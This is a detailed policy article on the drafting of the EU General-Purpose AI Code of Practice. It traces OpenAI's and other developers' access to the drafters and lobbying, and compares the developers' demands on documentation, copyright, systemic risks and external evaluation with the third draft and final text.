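# OpenAI and the drafting of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

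## How the Code was drafted and what access OpenAI had

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that tells developers of large AI models how to meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, and about 1,000 participants, including OpenAI, could comment on the drafts. OpenAI would later use the finished Code to show that it obeys the Act, so its access to the experts who wrote it matters.

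### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. OpenAI is a provider despite being an American company, because the Act covers anyone who offers a model in the EU.

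Article 53 sets duties for all providers of these models. OpenAI summarised them for its customers in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024). A provider must write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces this part of the law. It must also document the model for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and supply a summary of the content used in training.

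Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. They must also notify the Commission when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk.

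The Act does not specify how thorough a model evaluation must be or what an adequate copyright policy contains. Article 56 leaves those details to codes of practice. The AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics, other industry and independent experts "may support the process". This difference in roles is relevant to the later dispute over access.

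A provider that signs the Code can show compliance by following it. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other routes. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove in some other adequate way that it meets them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to make its own case on transparency and copyright. This takes effort because, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a non-signatory has to show that its own methods work as well as the Code's.

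The Code gained this legal effect only after the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, assessed its adequacy and decided that it was a valid way to show compliance. The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act. If the Code had failed the assessment, the Commission could have written common rules instead.

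Signing the Code is voluntary, but it would achieve little if the main developers refused to sign. This gave developers leverage that no other participant had. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to measure success by whether large technology companies signed, which let those companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Their example is Meta, which announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. They give no such example for OpenAI.

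### The chairs and the timetable

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, with applications due by 25 August. The call, published by the European Commission, was open to model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts. A public consultation held at the same time drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people then attended the online opening meeting (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, 2024).

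Four working groups divided up the subject, and the AI Office appointed independent experts as their chairs and vice-chairs. The auditing firm BABL AI listed the groups in *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

- Transparency and copyright, under Nuria Oliver, who works on human-centred AI, and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert.
- Risk assessment, under Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna.
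- Technical risk mitigation, under Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning.
- Internal risk management, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works on digital rights.

Five chairs and eight vice-chairs, all called "the chairs" below, wrote the text. The participants commented on it, and the developers' formal role was also to comment.

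The plan was for three rounds of drafting and a final text in April 2025. In each round, participants could comment at an online meeting or in writing within two weeks. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third, nearly a month late, on 11 March 2025. Article 56 required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but none was ready by then. The AI Office told participants by email only that the text would appear before August, as Cynthia Kroet of Euronews reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The final version came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could begin enforcing those duties one year later for new models and two years later for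 models already on the market.

### OpenAI's part in the process

OpenAI published its primer on the same day as the AI Office's call. In it, the company said it was committed to complying with the Act and looked forward to working closely with the AI Office while the codes were drafted over the following nine months. On 25 September 2024 it signed the three core commitments of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the law. Signatories promise to adopt an AI governance strategy, to identify as far as feasible which of their systems fall in high-risk areas, and to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but the commitments do not address what the Code should contain.

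Reuters was the first to report that OpenAI wanted a place in the working groups. *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act* (2024), which The News International also carried, cited one unnamed person who said that the company had applied. On 11 July 2025, the day it announced that it would sign the Code, OpenAI confirmed its involvement in an update to the primer, writing that it had been "taking part in the elaboration of the Code".

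OpenAI had lobbied in Brussels before. TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* used documents released by the Commission to show that the company had pressed for a lighter AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for AI regulation around the world. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* adds that the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included amendments OpenAI had proposed.

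National records partly show who did this work during the drafting. Martin Signoux, OpenAI's policy lead for Europe, and his colleague Julie Lavet appear in Irish government documents obtained by The Currency. OpenAI representatives met officials of Ireland's Department of Enterprise at an industry dinner in Galway in September 2024 and again at a formal meeting in early October. They were interested in how Ireland would enforce the AI rules, which is separate from the Code. Signoux and Lavet are also named in the German parliament's lobby register, where the entry *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026) dates the company's registration to April 2024. As of August 2026, the entry lists six lobbyists, staff time equal to a quarter of one full-time post, spending of €180,001 to €190,000 in 2025, and a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany as one of two specific aims. These figures cover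 only lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, so they don't show what OpenAI spent on the Code in Brussels.

### The provider workshops

The Commission openly stated in its July 2024 call that providers, as the "main addressees" of the Code, would meet the chairs in dedicated workshops in every drafting round, in addition to having seats in the plenary. It also promised openness, for instance by taking minutes and sharing them with all participants.

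The first of these provider workshops took place on 23 October 2024, as the Commission had announced in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024). No draft existed yet, and the working groups would not discuss one until the week of 18 November. *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, a notice reposted by the IoT Council, gives the public consultation and the workshop with providers as the first draft's sources. Developers could therefore discuss the Code's content with the chairs before there was a text, while the other participants had mainly their written answers to the consultation.

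Most of what is public about access to the drafting process comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report that Corporate Europe Observatory produced with LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on politics, and they do not present the report as neutral. It draws on interviews with people inside the process, several of them anonymous, and on lobby papers, some of them confidential.

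According to the report, 15 US companies were invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of all invitees. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Anthropic and Hugging Face. European developers such as Mistral AI were also invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and the report's sources said the promised minutes never reached them. The European Commission had repeated that promise when it published the second draft.

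The other participants met the chairs in large online sessions. They had to submit questions in advance through Slido, a polling tool where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meeting they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council could not get a list of the participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

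The Commission describes the same meetings more favorably, saying that participants gave spoken feedback, put questions to the chairs and answered live polls, and that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. The two accounts are compatible. Participants could speak, but they had to apply for a slot, and the report says the deadline sometimes fell before they had seen the document under discussion. Everyone could submit written comments, which were useful but a weaker form of access than a conversation with the drafters.

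The report contains little about OpenAI beyond including it on a "reported" list of invitees. It does not show how many workshops OpenAI attended, whom it sent or what they said. The lobby papers it quotes come from Meta, Google and Microsoft, so they are evidence of those companies' objections, not OpenAI's. OpenAI says it took part in drawing up the Code, so it probably used the invitation. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI had a channel to the chairs that some 350 organisations lacked, and that nobody outside has documented how it used that channel.

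### The case for the Commission

According to the report, Google complained of the opposite imbalance in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since developers made up fewer than one in ten of the participating organisations by the report's figures. But the chairs were not counting votes, so a company that could explain its position to them directly did not need a majority in the plenary.

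The better defence of the workshops rests on the AI Act itself, because Article 56 names providers first and they have to carry out what the Code says. Drafters who want to know whether a testing requirement is workable need to ask the people who would run the tests. In comments for the report, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Commission gave developers direct access but also let in civil society, which the Act did not require.

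The Commission did not use this argument in its public reply. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that no one "received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to accept, because the Commission's own call had set up a channel only for providers.

### The charge of early access and the Ombudsman complaint

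A sharper accusation followed on 30 June 2025, ten days before publication. Paul Nemitz, who had retired as a Commission director that year, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a small group of leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest draft. If true, this went well beyond the workshops, which the rules of the process provided for. Nothing in the July 2024 call suggested that some participants would see a draft that others could not. The access would also have come while the chairs were settling the final wording.

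The evidence for this charge is thin, though. Nemitz and Oueslati made it in an opinion article that cites no document or witness and does not name the companies. OpenAI fits the description of a leading US developer, but that does not prove it saw the text early. Nemitz's long career in the Commission is a reason to take the charge seriously, but the charge still needs a source.

The one formal complaint about the process concerned the outside help that the AI Office had hired. A consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS supported the drafting. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three collected questions to prepare for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments before these went to the chairs. Handling the comments was the sensitive task, because whoever summarises several hundred submissions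 has some say over which points reach the chairs.

All three had links to model developers. Wavestone had helped introduce Microsoft's Copilot assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's paying corporate members include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The report identifies no tie between any of the three and OpenAI. The nearest link is through Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The report also did not find that a consultant had slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who was consulted for the report, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they were legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view.

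On 4 June 2025, the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have refused the contract, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They told Table.Media that the Commission had not yet answered their follow-up questions (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). No decision on the complaint had come to light by early December 2026. The Ombudsman has since dealt with other complaints about AI rules. One, described in the *Annual Report 2025*, concerns openness and balance in the writing of technical standards for AI. Another, closed in October 2026, was about data on the energy that general-purpose models consume. Neither deals with the consultants or the provider workshops.

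## The first two drafts and the developers' objections

The chairs published two drafts in late 2024. OpenAI could comment on both, but none of its comments are public. The fullest record of what developers wanted is a confidential seven-page paper on the second draft, which several unnamed companies endorsed and Google sent to the German government. The companies' main argument was that the chairs had gone beyond the AI Act. They were right about some measures, but several others they objected to are in the Act.

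### What the chairs proposed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November and set out 22 measures in about 36 pages. The chairs called it "light in detail". Under the draft, all providers would document their models for the AI Office and for companies building on those models. They would also adopt a copyright policy and stay within the limits of the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right.

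Most of the draft concerned models with systemic risk. Their providers would write a safety and security framework, collect evidence of risks throughout a model's life, have independent experts assess those risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The chairs' list of systemic risks covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over powerful AI, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

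The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December and was nearly twice as long as the first. The chairs divided its 21 commitments into measures and key performance indicators (KPIs), which are concrete signs that a provider has met a commitment. Providers would state how many parameters a model has, check datasets they got from others, and repeat their evaluations every six months. They would also give external evaluators deep access to their models and keep model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on dedicated devices.

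The chairs warned that little of this was settled. They had only a few weeks to work through the comments on the first draft, so they might still revise passages they had left unchanged. They also assumed that only a few models would carry systemic risk, and said they might have to rewrite much of the text if that proved wrong. The developers doubted this assumption and wrote that a growing number of models would pass the Act's computing threshold.

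### Whose objections are on record

The joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is marked confidential on every page. It is written on behalf of unnamed providers of general-purpose AI models and says it may not cover all of each company's views. It is public only because Germany's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to the parliament and the government. According to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), Google's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025. The deadline for comments to the chairs had passed on 15 January, but member states would later help decide on the AI Board whether the Code was adequate, so it made sense to lobby a national ministry.

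Google almost certainly endorsed the joint paper, and Microsoft probably did. An unsigned two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, has passages that match the joint paper nearly word for word, including most of its complaint about technical documentation. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the shorter paper to the economy ministry on 10 February, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Either Microsoft helped to write the joint paper or wording from one paper was reused in the other.

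Two more unsigned papers came from Google, which sent both on 17 February. The finance ministry received a *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* in English, and members of the Bundestag received a one-page German note, *AI Act Code of Practice*. The papers make the same case, but Google told the ministry that "members of civil society" led the working groups, while it correctly told the parliamentarians that academic experts did.

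Nothing in the German Bundestag's lobby register connects OpenAI to any of these papers. Its record for the drafting period, the Lobbyregister's *EU AI Act* (2024), says in one sentence that it aims to establish "innovative and competitive" AI regulation in Germany and Europe. Google and Microsoft each list six papers under their AI projects, while OpenAI's entries listed none in December 2025 or August 2026. OpenAI was also a small lobbyist in Berlin at the time, with reported spending of €10,001 to €20,000 in 2024. The lack of a filing does not rule out that OpenAI endorsed the joint paper, because Google's deposit would have made the text public anyway.

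OpenAI's views are also missing from other likely sources. The Irish documents obtained by The Currency concern enforcement and contain no known comments on the drafts. Some participants published their answers to the chairs' surveys, but OpenAI did not, and its European policy staff are not known to have discussed particular measures in any press interview. OpenAI may have objected to all, some or none of what follows. In the rest of this section, "the developers" means the unnamed companies behind the joint paper.

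### The claim that the Code went beyond the Act

Google called the problem "scope creep" and told the finance ministry that the chairs were reviving ideas that lawmakers had "debated and rejected". A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025) later made the same argument about the third draft, and warned that the Commission would overstep its powers if it approved that text unchanged. A voluntary code can ask for more than the law does, but this one was meant to show companies how to comply with the law. The developers therefore wanted the chairs to mark clearly which measures counted towards compliance and which were only encouraged.

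The developers first objected to the documentation rules. They wrote that the rules on parameters, data, computing resources, energy, release dates and distribution methods "go far beyond the legal text" and could expose trade secrets. They wanted to give size bands instead of exact parameter counts, and a general statement about testing instead of a description of every test and its result.

The Act contradicts much of this claim. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to include the number of parameters, the release date and the methods of distribution. Annex XII requires providers to give the parameter count to companies that build on the model. Article 53 requires documentation of the testing process and evaluation results, so a general statement would not be enough. The same article requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential.

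The developers had a better case on energy. Annex XI requires only the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The developers said the draft also covered the hardware's ownership and location, the cost of the energy and the resulting emissions, none of which is in the annex. They also said that publishing the location of data centres would help attackers, though this matters less for information that goes only to a regulator.

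They also wanted to delete a requirement to document "model reach", or how widely people use a model, arguing that the number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. That is a fair point about risk, since a little-used model can still be dangerous. But the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach, and its criteria for identifying models with systemic risk include the number of registered users.

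### Copyright

The developers objected to six of the copyright measures:

| Measure | What providers would do | The developers' reason against it | Change they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Check the copyright compliance of third-party datasets | Dataset suppliers may give no information, and developers would have to prove their innocence | Delete |
| 2.4 | Ensure lawful access to the works they use | "Lawful access" is unclear, and the burden of proof is again reversed | Delete, or only encourage |
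| 2.5 | Avoid training on known piracy sites | Lists of such sites may be unreliable, and training on them can help to detect piracy | Narrow and simplify |
| 2.7 | Respect further kinds of rights reservation | Nobody knows which standards count, and no authoritative source shows who owns a work | Delete, or require "reasonable" in place of "best" efforts |
| 2.9 | Prevent overfitting, where a model learns its training data so closely that it may reproduce it | The concept is vague, and overfitting is sometimes useful | Leave the risk to companies further down the chain |
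| 2.11 | Name a contact for copyright complaints | There are too many rights holders, and data cannot be removed from a trained model | None stated; they questioned its value |

They also argued that only courts may interpret copyright law, and that the chairs were turning the AI Office into a copyright regulator and extending EU law to training done outside the EU.

Article 53 requires developers to have a copyright policy that, in particular, identifies and respects rights reservations, using state-of-the-art technology. The chairs tried to put this into practice with Measure 2.7. Deleting the measure would have weakened the Code on the one copyright duty that the Act describes in any detail. The EU's 2019 copyright directive had already made lawful access a condition for text and data mining. The developers' objection about third-party datasets was stronger, because the Act does not mention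 them. But a copyright policy that ignored these datasets would cover only part of a model's training data.

Recital 106 says that the copyright duty applies to any provider on the EU market, wherever it trains its models. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, so the developers objected to the chairs writing them into the Code's preamble.

Rights holders thought the same chapter was too weak. Both drafts would have fully committed providers to respecting only one kind of rights reservation, the Robot Exclusion Protocol (robots.txt), a file in which a website's operator tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. For all other kinds, providers would make their "best efforts". COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, reported that rights holders and civil society strongly criticised this approach, and it agreed with them. The chair answered that robots.txt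 was the only technical solution in wide use. COMMUNIA did not think this settled the matter, because the parties had not yet agreed on standards and the protocol had conceptual shortcomings.

The umbrella organisations of Europe's cultural, creative and media industries went further, saying in a statement quoted in urheber.info's *intellectual property for all* that without substantial improvement the Code would "directly conflict with EU law, including copyright law". The developers also told the chairs that the text conflicted with the law, but because it demanded too much rather than too little.

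### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The developers welcomed some changes to the list of risks. Between the drafts, the chairs had narrowed "persuasion and manipulation" to "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and dropped misinformation and the homogenisation of knowledge. The developers also wanted large-scale discrimination removed. They argued that it does not stem specifically from a model's most advanced capabilities and depends heavily on how other companies use the model, so it is hard to measure in the model alone. The chairs had raised the question of removing it in their feedback form.

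The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, instead asked the chairs to broaden this risk in its comments on the first draft. It wanted the words "large-scale" removed because they could make discrimination against small minorities a lower priority. It cited evidence of serious bias in current models and said companies would probably use them in many kinds of decisions.

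The Act partly supports both sides. Article 3 defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which supports the developers. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights, and CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) later pointed out that Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk. The chairs could legally have left discrimination out of the code, but including it was hardly an overreach.

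Civil society also objected to the tone of the first draft. *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), by ALLAI, a Dutch group that works on responsible AI, noted that the original consultation had been about "trustworthy" general-purpose AI. The chairs' guiding principles in the first draft included support for "the AI safety ecosystem". In the second draft, the chairs wrote of "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI". ALLAI's comment may have contributed to this change, but the chairs did not give a reason.

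### External evaluators: the "red line"

The developers used the phrase "red line" only for the access that external evaluators would get. An evaluator normally tests a model through an API, an interface for sending it questions and receiving answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's inner workings, and with white-box access, potentially all of them, including the weights. Measure 10.9 provided for both kinds of access, and Measure 16.2 for "non-restrictive" access.

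The developers said that this would create security holes and put their intellectual property at risk. They wanted to give outsiders access only through APIs and to decide themselves whether to publish the results. Microsoft's paper added that evaluators could ask for enough time, engineering support and computing budgets. It proposed that the chairs recognise looser forms of outside scrutiny, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

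The developers also wanted external assessment to be optional, and encouraged only if two conditions held: the company lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, and it could not show that its model added no substantial risk beyond that of models already on the market. The developers of the most capable models tend to have the most expertise, so they would seldom meet the first condition. The main exception, which the developers gave as an example, would be a test that needed secret national security information.

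The claim of overreach is strongest on external testing. Article 55 requires model testing but does not say that an outsider must do it, and Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate". But limiting outside testers to API access has no basis in the Act either. When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, it can appoint independent experts and ask for deeper access, including to source code, so lawmakers evidently did not think API access would always be enough.

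### Model weights and reporting

The developers, who had argued that deep access would endanger their models, also asked the chairs to delete measures 12.3 and 12.4, which protected model weights. They said that intellectual property law already covers weights, that the rule on dedicated devices was too prescriptive, and that revealing where weights are stored would help attackers. The first reason is weak, because intellectual property law lets a company sue over a theft but does not physically prevent it. Providers would also still have their separate security duty under Article 55. Microsoft asked for less in its own paper, proposing to replace the detailed rules with risk-based measures that draw on existing security standards such as ISO 27001.

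The developers' main objection to the reporting requirements was their frequency. They wanted Measure 6.4 to require new evaluations after "material changes" instead of every six months, so that safety staff could spend their time on more useful work. The chairs had chosen the six-month interval themselves, since the Act sets none. But a model can become riskier without any change by its developer, for instance when users connect it to new tools. The developers did not say whether that would count as a material change.

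They also wanted to drop the regular checks on whether a company was following its own safety framework, or at least make them yearly. They would promise only to "consider" future AI Office guidance and templates on serious incidents, because these had not yet been published. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, by contrast asked the chairs to supply ready-made templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency, because these would make compliance cheaper for smaller companies.

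## From the third draft to the final text

Between March and July 2025, the chairs met three of the eight developer demands traced below, partly met three and refused two. They also made several copyright rules stricter. OpenAI is on record in these months as asking for simpler rules and more time, but not for any particular change to the text.

### Eight demands compared

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs cut the 16 to ten in the final Code, which was published on 10 July. Peukert and Castets-Renard set out the final copyright rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out those on systemic risk in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose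 AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*.

The demands in the table come from the joint provider paper on the second draft, which OpenAI may or may not have endorsed.

| Demand | Third draft | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document less about each model, with ranges in place of exact figures | One standard form, with dataset sizes to two significant figures; regulators get their items only on request | Standard form kept, still on request for regulators | Half met |
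| Drop checks on third-party datasets | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the supplier's crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No such measure | Met |
| Narrow the rule on piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers off piracy sites recognised by courts or authorities | A firm duty to keep crawlers off sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers | Half met |
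| Reconsider the contact point for copyright complaints | Contact point and complaints procedure; companies may refuse unfounded or excessive complaints | Both kept, plus a duty to act on complaints within a reasonable time | Refused |
| Take large-scale discrimination off the list of systemic risks | Moved to a list of other risks for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess | Met |
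| Make external evaluation optional | Required before release unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exceptions | Refused |
| Re-evaluate after material changes, not every six months | Assessment "at appropriate points" in a model's life | After material changes, and every six months for a company's most capable models unless they have not changed | Half met |
| Less prescriptive detail | No key performance indicators (KPIs) | No KPIs | Met |

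On documentation, the chairs mainly changed who sees the information. They marked each item on the form to show whether it was meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The AI Office must state why it needs an item.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper from April, welcomed the draft's closer fit with the AI Act but still objected to several items, including exact dataset sizes, methods for making synthetic data, and the computing power a model uses in service. The paper almost certainly came from Microsoft, because Germany's Lobbyregister (2025) lists a five-page paper sent to the economy ministry on 8 April under the same project as Microsoft's February paper.

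The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, made the opposite complaint, that companies would have to publish only their contact details. That was true of the documentation rules, which encouraged companies to publish more. But the Act itself requires companies to provide this documentation only to regulators and to companies that build on their models.

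The developers did better on timing. They had asked for checks of a company's safety framework at most once a year, and the final text requires a check every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Between full assessments of a model, companies run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves.

### Discrimination

The second draft required every provider of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third required this only if the provider could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that this left providers to decide what was foreseeable.

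Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also objected, in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They were alarmed that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society groups made the same complaint in an open letter, which also mentioned privacy violations and child sexual abuse material.

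The chairs partly met this criticism in the final text. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues also require companies to carry out a structured search for other systemic risks and to consider risks to fundamental rights as part of it. But a company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination has nothing further to test, so the developers kept most of what they had gained in March.

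They also failed to get harmful manipulation removed from the list. Microsoft argued in its April paper that manipulation depends mostly on how companies deploy a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, also called the category too broad to assess at the model level.

### External evaluators and security

The developers had called deep access for external evaluators a "red line", but the chairs kept external evaluation mandatory in the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said companies would find it harder to exempt themselves than under the second draft.

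In April, Microsoft again asked for external evaluation to be voluntary. Its paper repeated the joint paper's two conditions, on added risk and missing expertise, and added a third, that the company could find qualified evaluators. The final exceptions resemble the conditions on added risk and on finding evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company may go without outside evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts. The chairs did not accept in-house expertise as a reason to go without them, although that condition mattered most to large developers.

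The chairs also refused to limit evaluators to API access. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the rules, adequate access can include a model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it generates before answering) and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. After release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions, though this can be through an API. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The developers had wanted to decide whether to publish results.

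The companies got more of what they wanted on security. The third draft required them to meet at least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which meant protecting unreleased model weights against well-resourced non-state attackers. The final text replaces this fixed external benchmark with a security goal that each company sets for itself. This loosens the requirement only partly, because the goal must still cover outside attackers and insiders, and a company that departs from the listed safeguards must achieve the same objectives in another way. Microsoft had asked for a more flexible approach of this kind in February.

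### Copyright

The chairs' most complete concession on copyright was to drop the measure on third-party datasets from the final text. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard had already reduced the required check to reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt, and added that companies need not check individual works. Under the final text, a signatory does not breach the Code by training on data that someone else scraped in violation of robots.txt, though it may still be breaking copyright law, and the text includes a reminder of this.

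The other copyright rules became stricter after March. Under the third draft, companies would have made "best efforts" to respect rights reservations expressed by means other than robots.txt. The developers had wanted only "reasonable" efforts, or no such measure. The final text drops the word "efforts" and commits signatories to identifying and complying with these reservations. The duty covers only reservations made through protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are widely used and generally agreed, so its practical effect depends on whether AI companies and rights holders can agree on such protocols.

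The third draft required signatories to make reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising works so thoroughly that it repeatedly produced infringing copies. The final text requires them to build in "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing output, even if it happens only once.

The law firm Paul, Weiss saw a general movement from prescriptive copyright duties towards principles, which is a fair description of the whole drafting period but not of the last four months. The third draft required companies both to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service and to make reasonable efforts to prevent infringing output. Corporate Europe Observatory was therefore wrong to report in April that the chairs had replaced a ban on infringing uses with mere "reasonable efforts".

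### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI published its *EU Economic Blueprint* in April 2025, after the 30 March deadline for written comments on the third draft. In its announcement, OpenAI said EU policymakers should simplify the digital rulebook, eliminate "redundant or obsolete proposals" and harmonise rules. Its most specific proposals included at least tripling the EU's computing capacity by 2030, a €1 billion investment fund and AI training for 100 million people. The announcement does not mention the Code or copyright.

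The Blueprint's tone was sharper. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach to regulating AI. OpenAI also wanted a unified legal framework by 2026. According to heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU*, the company supported the AI Act but hoped for a "Digital Simplification Package", and counted 100 laws and 270 regulators across the EU. Neither outlet reported a request about the Code. The Blueprint is good evidence that OpenAI wanted lighter regulation in general, but it does not connect the company to any item in the table.

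In May, while the chairs were still working on the final text, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft met Werner Stengg, an official in Virkkunen's cabinet. According to the minutes, reported in Kroet's *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code*, the companies asked for a Code that was "as simple as possible" to avoid redundant reporting, enough time to implement it after publication, and no requirements beyond the scope of the AI Act.

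The requests were joint, so they do not show what OpenAI itself emphasised or whether it raised anything else. They closely resemble Microsoft's separate requests. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper filed under Microsoft's project in June, sought a "grace period" beyond 2 August for companies that signed.

The companies got part of what they had asked Stengg for. The chairs simplified the safety chapter, for example by replacing the separate commitment on adequacy assessments with a check of the safety framework under the framework commitment. The legal duties still began on 2 August, but the AI Office said that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, published in July, that it had argued for simplification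 and harmonisation.

### Did pressure change the text?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that industry lobbying influenced the code. Their best example is the risk of discrimination. They found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for this risk to become optional, and the chairs then made that change in the third draft. The shared wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, which the joint provider paper also suggests, but weaker evidence that they persuaded the chairs, who had themselves asked participants whether discrimination should stay on the list.

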